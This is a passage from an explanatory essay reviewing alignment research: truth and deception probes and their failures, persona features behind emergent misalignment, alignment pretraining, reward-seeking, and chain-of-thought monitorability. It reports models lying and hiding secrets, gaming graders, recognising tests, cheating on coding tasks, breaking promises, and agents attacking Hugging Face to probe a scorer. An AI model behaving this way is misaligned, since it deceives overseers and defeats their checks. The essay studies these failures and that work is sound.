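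1. The researcher turns each yes-or-no question into a *contrast pair*. For "Are cats mammals?", the text *x*⁺ is the question followed by "Yes", and *x*⁻ is the question followed by "No".
2. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activations. The most obvious difference between them is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. This is the *normalization* step.
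3. A linear probe converts the normalized activations φ into a probability that the text is true, *p*(*x*) = σ(θ·φ(*x*) + *b*). Here θ holds the probe's weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
4. The researcher adjusts θ and *b* to minimise the average over all pairs of

(*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second penalises one whose answer is uncertain. Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. These add up to 1.1, so the first term is 0.1² = 0.01. The second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything is consistent but useless, and the second term gives it a loss of 0.25.

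To get an answer, the researcher averages *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). In the first example this gives 0.85, which means "Yes". The pair (0.2, 0.9) has the same loss but means "No", so the loss does not determine which end of the direction represents truth. Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation was more accurate on each test set, though they also described a way to choose, in principle, without labels.

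CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one option. These averages cover five models and exclude a sixth that had already been trained on most of the test datasets. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most of the models, but it lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS was still 83.8% accurate on that model.

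This was early evidence that a model's answers can change while the information inside it stays readable. But the models were small by today's standards, and their wrong answers came from imitating a prompt, so the experiment didn't test a model with an incentive to hide information.

### Other features that are just as consistent

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that consistency does not single out truth. Their proof applies to any feature *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If a probe gives *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. Both terms of the loss are then 0, the lowest possible value, even if *h* is unrelated to whether the answer is true.

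The proof has the same weakness as the argument from counting the possible goals of a scheming AI. It shows that a perfect probe exists for every such feature, but most of these probes may not be linear, and training may not find the ones that are. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this and ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice.

In one experiment, researchers wrote prompts asking whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many runs of CCS, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, learned to detect the added word perfectly. In a second experiment, the researchers added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted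 her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without stating her answer to each question. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the questions that her attitude affected.

The Alice results matter more than the banana result, because they reproduce part of the SmartVault problem in a real network. Alice's answers would be as consistent as the truth, since she would not say both "Yes" and "No" to the same question. A human observer's beliefs about the diamond would be consistent in the same way, so CCS gives no reason to prefer the direct translator to the human simulator.

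Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS makes similar predictions to a much simpler method that uses the direction in which the members of the contrast pairs differ most. The consistency condition therefore had little effect on the predictions, and CCS mostly found whatever feature was most prominent. Normalization removes the most prominent difference, but as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

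Some of the prompts were contrived. One told the model that everyone agrees with Alice and copies her answers, and in a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only after the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Burns had identified a real property of truth, but it was too weak to distinguish truth from distractions like this. A researcher who noticed such a distraction could remove it, but CCS provides no way to recognise one that nobody has noticed, which is when an auditor would most need to rely on it.

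### The quirky models

Labels on easy questions helped more than consistency. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and two colleagues trained 96 models, covering eight base models and twelve sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In arithmetic, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. The researchers then fitted probes using the correct answers to Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

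They measured success with *AUROC*, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour the probe recovered:

(*A*_probe − *A*_Bob) / (*A*_Alice − *A*_Bob).

For hard questions, *A*_Bob averaged 0.53 and *A*_Alice averaged 0.87. The best probing method recovered 75% of the gap between them, for an AUROC of about 0.79. It recovered 89% when the questions did not also get harder. CCS recovered 54% when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it as its designers intended, to all the questions without labels.

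Alice's labels fit two different probes, one that reads the correct answer and one that reads what the model is about to output. In the middle layers, training usually produced the first. In later layers, it was harder to predict which one training would produce. Because the labels fit both probes, the middle-layer result gives some support to the view that real networks are less difficult than the worst cases ARC's breaker proposes.

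The test was also fairly easy. The researchers made only small changes to models that could already answer many of the questions, and the training didn't reward making that knowledge harder for a probe to find. Bob's mistakes followed simple rules, while the human simulator models everything a person would believe.

### Truth and deception probes in 2025 and 2026

How well a probe detects truth depends on the layer and the model, even for plain factual statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that classified simple statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. Between the fourth and tenth layers, the same probes got nearly every statement containing "not" backwards, with an AUROC of about 0. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some language models have no consistent truth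 direction, although more capable models tend to represent truth more consistently.

Ying and colleagues tested probes for five kinds of truth in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including facts about the world, logic and statements about fiction. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with the user. Part of the cause was *post-training*, the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. On such answers, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 afterwards. Post-training can therefore weaken a probe even when the architecture stays the same and the developer isn't trying to evade detection.

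Broader training data can fix some of these failures. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their domains, it worked on all of them, including flattery. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that deception probes on Google's Gemma 3 models were fragile mainly because their training data was too narrow. Probes trained on varied writing styles reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on styles not in their training data.

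Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues were less successful in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), where they trained language models, instead of probes, to recognise lies. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but stayed at 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, and more varied training data did not help.

These results are compatible. Ying and colleagues trained their combined probe on examples of every kind of lie they tested it on, so their result shows that a general direction exists but not that anyone could find it without those examples. Kumar tested probes on new styles of deception, whereas Hopkins and colleagues tested detectors on new kinds. Variety in the training data seems to help most when the new case resembles something in that data, and an auditor looking for a new kind of lie cannot count on such a resemblance.

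In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, a probe with these error rates would raise about 14 false alarms for every deceptive response it caught.

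Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors on 31 models that had been instructed to lie. All four tended to work better on more capable models, which counts against the fear that probes stop working as models grow. But they did much worse on 13 models that the researchers had trained to lie. One of these, for instance, would reason that the user was female and then deny having any information about the user's gender. The Apollo-style probe's *balanced accuracy* (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. A new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A second language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible there.

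The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. The Apollo-style probe did about as badly when Cooney and colleagues instructed a model to keep the same secret about gender instead of training it to, so the probe probably couldn't handle that kind of lie. The new probe still scored 0.85 in that case, which suggests that training the model to lie weakened the probe. Nobody had trained any of these models to evade the detectors, and a model trained to do so could be harder to catch.

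A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that falsely denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. On Llama, checking only whether a reply denied knowledge ranked the lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using activations, so they compared false denials with honest ones in the same words. In this comparison, their main directions, built by having the models play deceptive and honest characters, did no better on Llama and Qwen than random directions could.

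They then built another direction from the difference between questions a model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. With thresholds set to flag 1% of honest answers, all six detectors they evaluated missed more than half of the lies on every model.

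Asking a model directly sometimes works better. Nineteen teams entered a lie-detection competition in July 2026. Al Zami and colleagues report that the winner of the final white-box track scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the strong hope well out of reach, and the other results support this view. No current probe can support a safety argument that depends on showing that a model is *not* lying. But the weak hope would be enough for someone who wants a reason to investigate further.

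### Carrying over a tool or a finding

When AI changes, researchers can keep tools and findings. A *tool* carries over if the same procedure gives useful results on the new system, even if they have to refit it. A *finding* carries over if what they learned about the old system is also true of the new one. For example, researchers can't simply copy a truth direction from Llama into Qwen, because the same position in the two models' activations represents different things, but the procedure for fitting a truth direction might still work on both.

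*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested whether three tools designed for transformers also work on Mamba and RWKV. These are *recurrent* networks, which read text in order and compress what they have read into an internal state of fixed size instead of using attention.

The *tuned lens* fits a simple transformation to each layer so that its activations predict the next word. This lets a researcher watch the prediction form as the text passes through the network. It worked on both recurrent designs, and Paulo and colleagues explain why. If *F* is the calculation that layer *l* performs, the lens only needs each layer to make an update of the form

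*h*_(*l*+1) = *h*_*l* + *F*_*l*(*h*_*l*).

Transformers, Mamba and RWKV all do this. The tool came from research on transformers but never depended on attention.

Steering also worked in recurrent networks, though often less strongly than in transformers. In a comparison of models with about 3 billion parameters, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer. Some behaviours barely changed in either model. The researchers could also steer the recurrent networks by changing their compressed state, an option transformers don't offer.

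In the quirky-model experiment, Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba and a similar transformer to give wrong answers for Bob, then fitted probes to Alice's easy questions. On Bob's hard questions, an ordinary supervised probe had an AUROC of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. The finding that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one therefore carried over to Mamba, which has no attention. CCS, which the researchers fitted without labels to all the questions, was equally weak on both models, scoring 0.54.

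This is good evidence that attention isn't needed to make truth readable, at least in small models. But Mamba and the transformer both learned from the same text by gradient descent, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a system that had learned mostly from something other than human writing. The results from Al Zami and colleagues suggest that training may matter more than architecture here. Their methods gave very different results on four transformers from different developers, and their main direction failed on Qwen even after they got the model to stay in character much more often.

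Paulo and colleagues did not test explanations of a network's *circuits*, the groups of connected parts that carry out a particular calculation. Such explanations are more likely to depend on the network's architecture. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), circuit explanations that refer to attention do not apply directly to recurrent networks, and it is still unclear how to trace a cause through repeated updates of an internal state.

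A smaller change to the architecture can also make a model harder to study. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer sends its input to a few of many specialised subnetworks. If a researcher alters an activation to see what it does, later layers may choose different subnetworks, making it hard to separate the direct effect of the alteration from the effect of using those subnetworks.

In 2024, Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared features and circuits in Mamba and transformers. Most features they extracted from one had a similar counterpart in the other. The circuits for continuing a repeated pattern were also alike, except that Mamba stored information about a word at the position after it. Someone using the transformer's circuit diagram to study Mamba would have understood the general mechanism but looked for the information in the wrong place.

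Newer designs raise further problems of this kind. A *looped* language model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a word. When Wenquan Lu and colleagues tried to read the intermediate steps of such a model in 2025, the results depended heavily on which layer they examined and how they decoded it. A *diffusion* language model starts with masked or scrambled text and refines many positions at once over several passes. Researchers probing such a model have to choose a pass as well as a layer, and a probe fitted to nearly finished text may not work on an early draft.

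### Do different networks converge?

Findings would carry over more reliably if capable networks came to represent the world in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do, calling this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They argued that few representations work well for many tasks, so as networks become good at more tasks, their representations should become more alike, even if the networks learn from different kinds of data.

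To measure how similarly two networks represent the same items, Huh and colleagues checked whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both. To compare a language model with a vision model, they used captions and the matching pictures. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. They left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or a real difference.

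Later evidence is mixed. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's document vectors into another's without matched examples, which would be very hard if the two models had little structure in common. Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that common measures of similarity tend to rise as networks get wider and deeper, whether or not the networks agree more. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but networks still agreed about which items were close neighbours.

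Convergence would make it more likely that a new network also has compact counterparts to concepts such as "diamond" or "bug". It would not by itself solve the SmartVault problem, because every network might also represent what a guard would say about the diamond, and a probe could read that representation instead. Most networks in these comparisons learned from data that people produced or selected, so some of the convergence could come from the data.

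### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) describes a new kind of structure, a small set of internal representations that a model can put into words and also uses to reason. Gurnee and colleagues compare it to the *global workspace*, a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The comparison is about function, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

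They found these representations with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would alter the network's final activations at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

*J*_*l* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_*l*.

Multiplying a layer's activations by *J*_*l* and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations generally make the model more likely to output, now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out concepts that could appear in the model's output in many situations, not just those about to appear in this one.

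When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read buggy code, the lens showed that the model had detected the bug. In safety tests, the lens sometimes produced words like "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the test. Removing these representations could reveal hidden harmful behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens produced "secretly" and "trick".

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the whole set of representations. The model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning that it did not write down. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone gives, because it shows that the model uses the representations that the lens reads. If complex reasoning does depend on this structure, developers are also less likely to lose it by accident than they would be to lose a feature that contributes nothing to performance.

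The researchers acknowledge that the lens is incomplete. Unless they extend the method, it finds only concepts that match a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. If a lie depends on a concept that no single token expresses, that concept could be missing from the list.

Anyone can compute the lens for a network that has a vocabulary and allows gradients, and results for several open models are already public. Sensible words from those models show only that the tool carries over. To show that the workspace does too, researchers would have to repeat the experiments that gave it its name. They could suppress the corresponding representations in models from several developers and check that complex reasoning declines much more than fluent writing. They would also need to suppress other sets of directions that account for as much of the activity,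 since removing almost anything that large might damage difficult reasoning first.

Choosing the layers and the number of active concepts in advance would help, because Gurnee and colleagues describe that number as somewhat arbitrary. Testing recurrent and looped networks would be especially informative. The brain's workspace is closely associated with recurrent activity, which a standard transformer lacks within a single pass. Finding the same division in both kinds of network would therefore suggest that it comes from the demands of reasoning rather than from one design.

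The hardest test would be a capable model that had learned very little from human text. The lens describes every concept using words the model might say, so it could show almost nothing even when a model was doing a lot of reasoning with concepts outside its vocabulary.

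## How far pretraining on human text can be relied on

Leading models learn from human writing first. Someone who thinks that stating alignment problems in general terms makes them needlessly hard can claim three benefits from this: the model already has human concepts, its behaviour starts from human-like characters, and people can question it in language. Each benefit would remove a different difficulty, and a model could lose one and keep the others.

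It is easier to state what a system should do if the system has learned human concepts. A statement that applies to any system has to define "the diamond is in the room" even for one that may represent only atoms. Turner's examples suggest that nobody can write a safe definition even for a goal as simple as making diamonds. If a model has learned from millions of sentences about diamonds, developers can name the target instead of defining it, though they still have to get the model to act on it.

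Learning to imitate human-like characters narrows down the goals a model might have. In the general formulation of the alignment problem, a system that behaves well in training could have any goal that produces the same behaviour there. A model that starts by imitating people is more likely to have familiar motives, such as helpfulness or ambition, and unlikely to have most of the stranger goals. It could still have bad motives, but developers have some idea of which ones to look for.

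A language model can answer questions, so it doesn't need a separate interface. It already puts some of what it has computed into sentences, whereas ARC had to attach a reporter to its predictor and hope that training would turn the reporter into a translator. But the model's sentences may not be honest, so that part of ARC's problem remains.

### Narrow training and broad changes of character

Some of the clearest evidence that models draw on human-like characters comes from narrow training that has unexpectedly broad effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers in one field at a time, then gave it 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour. After training on bad car advice, the model answered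 a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Wrong answers in every field had broad effects, while correct answers in the same fields did not. Jan Betley and colleagues had earlier discovered this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, by training a model on insecure code.

Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced emergent misalignment in the model o3-mini. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information about how to be malicious than a written answer does. Wang and colleagues suggested that the training drew on something the model already represented.

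They looked for it with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They fitted the tool to some of GPT-4o's pretraining data and compared the features before and after the bad training. Of 2.1 million features, they picked out ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. One, the "toxic persona", is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Adding this feature to the original model's activations caused misbehaviour, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the misbehaviour.

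In these tests, training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A small amount of training can therefore improve or worsen a model's character, which mostly helps whoever controls the last stage of training.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar effects in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of general questions, compared with less than 0.5% after training on harmless advice in the same fields. Strengthening a single feature in one model raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, while strengthening random features had almost no effect.

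Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on the stories did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. One possible explanation is that an answer given in the assistant's place shows how an AI assistant behaves, while a story about a villain does not. The language model's phrasing could also matter, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

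A model's existing tendencies also seem to affect the result of narrow training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on questions before narrow training partly predicted how aligned its answers to the same questions would be afterwards.

These experiments are mainly evidence about character. They also give some support to the claim about concepts, since the features behind the misbehaviour existed before the bad training. They provide little evidence about whether a model will describe itself honestly.

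### Post-training as choosing a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting a story or a forum discussion requires some model of the people in it. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what users see.

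To predict the effect of a training example, developers should ask what sort of character would give the answer it contains. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the prompt asks for insecure code, writing it is merely obedient, and training on the same code no longer causes broad misalignment.

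Text about AI seems to supply some of the characters a model can take on. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example of a goal that leads an AI to take over the world. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that particular goal.

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence that models keep concepts from pretraining after post-training. Sparse autoencoders fitted to a pretrained model usually still work on the post-trained version, and in one comparison fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues caution that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much carries over.

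It is unclear how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the model is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. An experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against pure simulation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin and would ask about dice if it landed heads, or for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. In many variants of this test, the pretrained model usually treated the two outcomes as about equally likely. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's. That could mean the model itself has preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits leak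 into other text the model writes.

Even if the account is right, post-training might select the wrong character. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) considers a model that has learned that it should act as an AI assistant. The model could settle on a sincerely helpful assistant or a deceptive one, and if both behaved identically, later tuning could not correct the choice. Developers would then have to make the sincere character more likely beforehand, for example by changing what the model learns about AI during pretraining.

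### Changing what the text says about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs made either aligned or misaligned choices in high-stakes situations. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option.

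| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices in scenarios the added documents covered | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and a larger effect than removing AI from the text. They also helped in scenarios that no document covered, so the models had not just memorised the right answers.

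All four models then received the same post-training on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did somewhat better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can target a behaviour more easily once a model represents it clearly. Learning from good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and their models only had to choose between two options, which is much simpler than acting as an agent.

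OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test closer to commercial practice. The researchers trained a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents during *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and post-training. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on mathematics, coding and other reasoning. On scenarios like those in the documents, good examples still helped and bad ones still hurt, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, good and bad examples usually gave similar results, and both did at least as well as adding no documents. When the model acted as an agent, the documents made no clear difference on average.

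This result is more relevant to a large reasoning model, but it is preliminary. The researchers used no safety training, and adding it or using more documents might have strengthened the effect. The result counts against the hope that stories about well-behaved AI will be enough to fix a model's character.

Documents about the model's own principles may work better. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which statement of principles they had learned about beforehand. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AIs improved behaviour in tests that looked nothing like that material. Training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test reduced blackmail but did not improve performance on a broader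 assessment that Anthropic had kept separate. These results suggest that developers can sometimes name a value and have the model apply it in new situations.

### The argument that this structure is eroding

Human text should influence a model most when later training changes the model little. Developers are using much more reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever behavior succeeds, whether or not a person would have behaved that way. With enough of this training, a model might learn to pursue goals in ways that don't come from any character in its pretraining text.

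Some systems have already learned goal-directed behaviour without starting from human text. Marks and colleagues point to chess and Go programs that began with random weights and reached superhuman strength without learning from human games. They expect that much more post-training will give language models more chances to learn such behaviour from scratch. They think this is most plausible in settings far from human experience, such as running hundreds of factories or working directly with data from industrial sensors.

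*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on those game-playing programs, proposes a more radical plan. AI agents would learn mostly from their own continuing interaction with the world, with rewards based on measured results instead of people's prior judgement of each action. An agent that started from human text might keep human concepts under this plan, but being rewarded for results would give it less reason to keep human motives. An agent that never learned from human text would have none of the three benefits and would be closer to the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects.

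A narrower concern about synthetic data is that as models learn more from text that other models wrote, human authors have less direct influence on their character, and one generation can pass its habits to the next. But synthetic text still uses human language and concepts, and Tice and colleagues used it to improve models' behaviour. Marks and colleagues also suggest that text about earlier assistants could give later models an established character to build on. Synthetic data could therefore weaken models' link to human motives more than their link to human concepts, and its effect depends on what developers include in it.

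### Whether heavily trained models pursue reward

If reinforcement learning weakens the character a model learned from human text, the model may come to pursue reward for its own sake. Its behaviour alone may not show this, because such a model also helps whenever the grader rewards helping.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, while in the other set these preferences were the other way round. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The researchers compared

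P(breaks promise | grader rewards completion) − P(breaks promise | grader rewards honesty).

A model that ignored the grader would have a difference near zero. The difference was 16 points (40% − 24%) for a version of OpenAI's o3 saved early in its reinforcement learning, and 78 points (87% − 9%) for a later version. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, beliefs about the grader also tended to affect behaviour more as training went on, while the effect of beliefs about users and developers stayed about the same. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

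These figures show that training for capability can make a model's good behaviour depend increasingly on what it expects the grader to reward. They don't measure how often a released model would break a promise, because the o3 versions came from a run without safety training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to have done so mainly to understand how a test's scorer worked.

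Giving a model a good character may not prevent later training from teaching it to misbehave. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, then rewarded it for breaking the rules. The model still learned to cheat on coding tasks and to answer harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

Reinforcement learning can also improve character. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic situations. They found improvements across dozens of tests, including in fields the training had not covered, that persisted under adversarial pressure. Scores on all but one of OpenAI's conversation tests also rose during reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their account predicted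 behaviour just as well at the end of 2025 as at the start, although developers had greatly expanded post-training that year.

The evidence therefore suggests that reinforcement learning's effect on a model's human-like character depends at least as much on what the training rewards as on how much of it there is. It does not show that reinforcement learning steadily erases that character. Developers cannot yet ensure that training rewards only what they intend. Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that it is still unclear whether scaling up current training would make models pursue reward robustly.

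He also thinks human text could make it easier for training to drift towards ambitious long-term goals, because the text contains many agents who have them. An AI with such a goal would have a reason to look aligned in every test, so further training could reinforce the goal instead of correcting it.

### Knowing human values and acting on them

A model can understand a value without acting on it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using a fictional world where the model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. They first trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter, a set of rules for making the choice. They then gave it 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same answer. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the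 charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the worked examples, or 2%, with cases where the right answer was to break the charter for profit. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still state the rules and endorsed them about as much as before.

The 2% figure makes the model seem more sensitive to small changes in its training data than it was. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well, so only the 164 replacements distinguished between them. But ordinary post-training may often be ambiguous in the same way, so a few badly chosen rewards could have a large effect.

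Baines and colleagues also tested how well a model follows rules it has learned about but not practised. They used examples that consistently favoured the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. Learning about the charter beforehand raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, so it helps but does not replace demonstrations.

Human concepts look like the most durable of the three benefits. The charter experiment changed what the model did without removing what it knew, and the late version of o3 sometimes acknowledged that it was going against its developers' wishes. A model that had lost the idea of honesty would also be worse at following instructions and predicting people, so training for capability has some tendency to preserve it. The same argument does not apply to good motives, because a model can often score well without them. (It also gives no assurance about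 concepts that people lack, which may matter more as AI goes beyond human knowledge.)

A model's answers about itself are less reliable than its fluency suggests. Asking the two models about the charter would not have revealed that one usually followed it and the other usually broke it. Some answers also describe a human character's life instead of the system's own situation. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that, while running a vending-machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and would deliver the goods in person. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes identified a question about users and graders as a test and gave the answer they predicted would be rewarded.

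A sincere character could also give a misleading answer. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. When the subject comes up, the model might learn to simulate someone whose knowledge stops in 2020. That character would be telling the truth as far as it knew, but the model would still have the information. An interviewer who suspected this could ask about other events of 2024 in the same conversation, or look for the knowledge in the model's activations.

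## How far readable chain of thought can be relied on

A model's descriptions of itself can be wrong without hurting its performance. Its chain of thought may be better evidence, because the model may need that text to reach an answer. If so, readable reasoning is *load-bearing structure*, which developers can't remove without losing capability. Otherwise it is *incidental structure*, which could disappear with little loss of capability. Supervisors care about the model's *monitorability*, meaning how well an observer can predict or detect its behaviour from its chain of thought.

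### Why a transformer may need to write

A transformer produces each token in one *forward pass*, in which activations move through the layers from first to last. Attention lets each layer use what the previous layer computed for earlier tokens, but no layer receives output from a later one. The last layer's result can reach the first layer only as a token that the model writes and then reads.

This limits how many steps the model can take one after another without writing. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and each needs the result of the one before, as when each number looked up in a table gives the location of the next. If the model has 80 layers and each layer performs one step, 12 passes cover only 960 steps, so the model needs at least 13 passes, linked by 12 generated tokens.

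Adding 1,000 numbers doesn't require written steps, because the model could add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds within a single pass. Only strictly serial work forces the model to write out intermediate results. A real layer can do several small steps, so the figure of 13 is only an illustration, but a fixed number of layers always limits how many serial steps fit in one pass.

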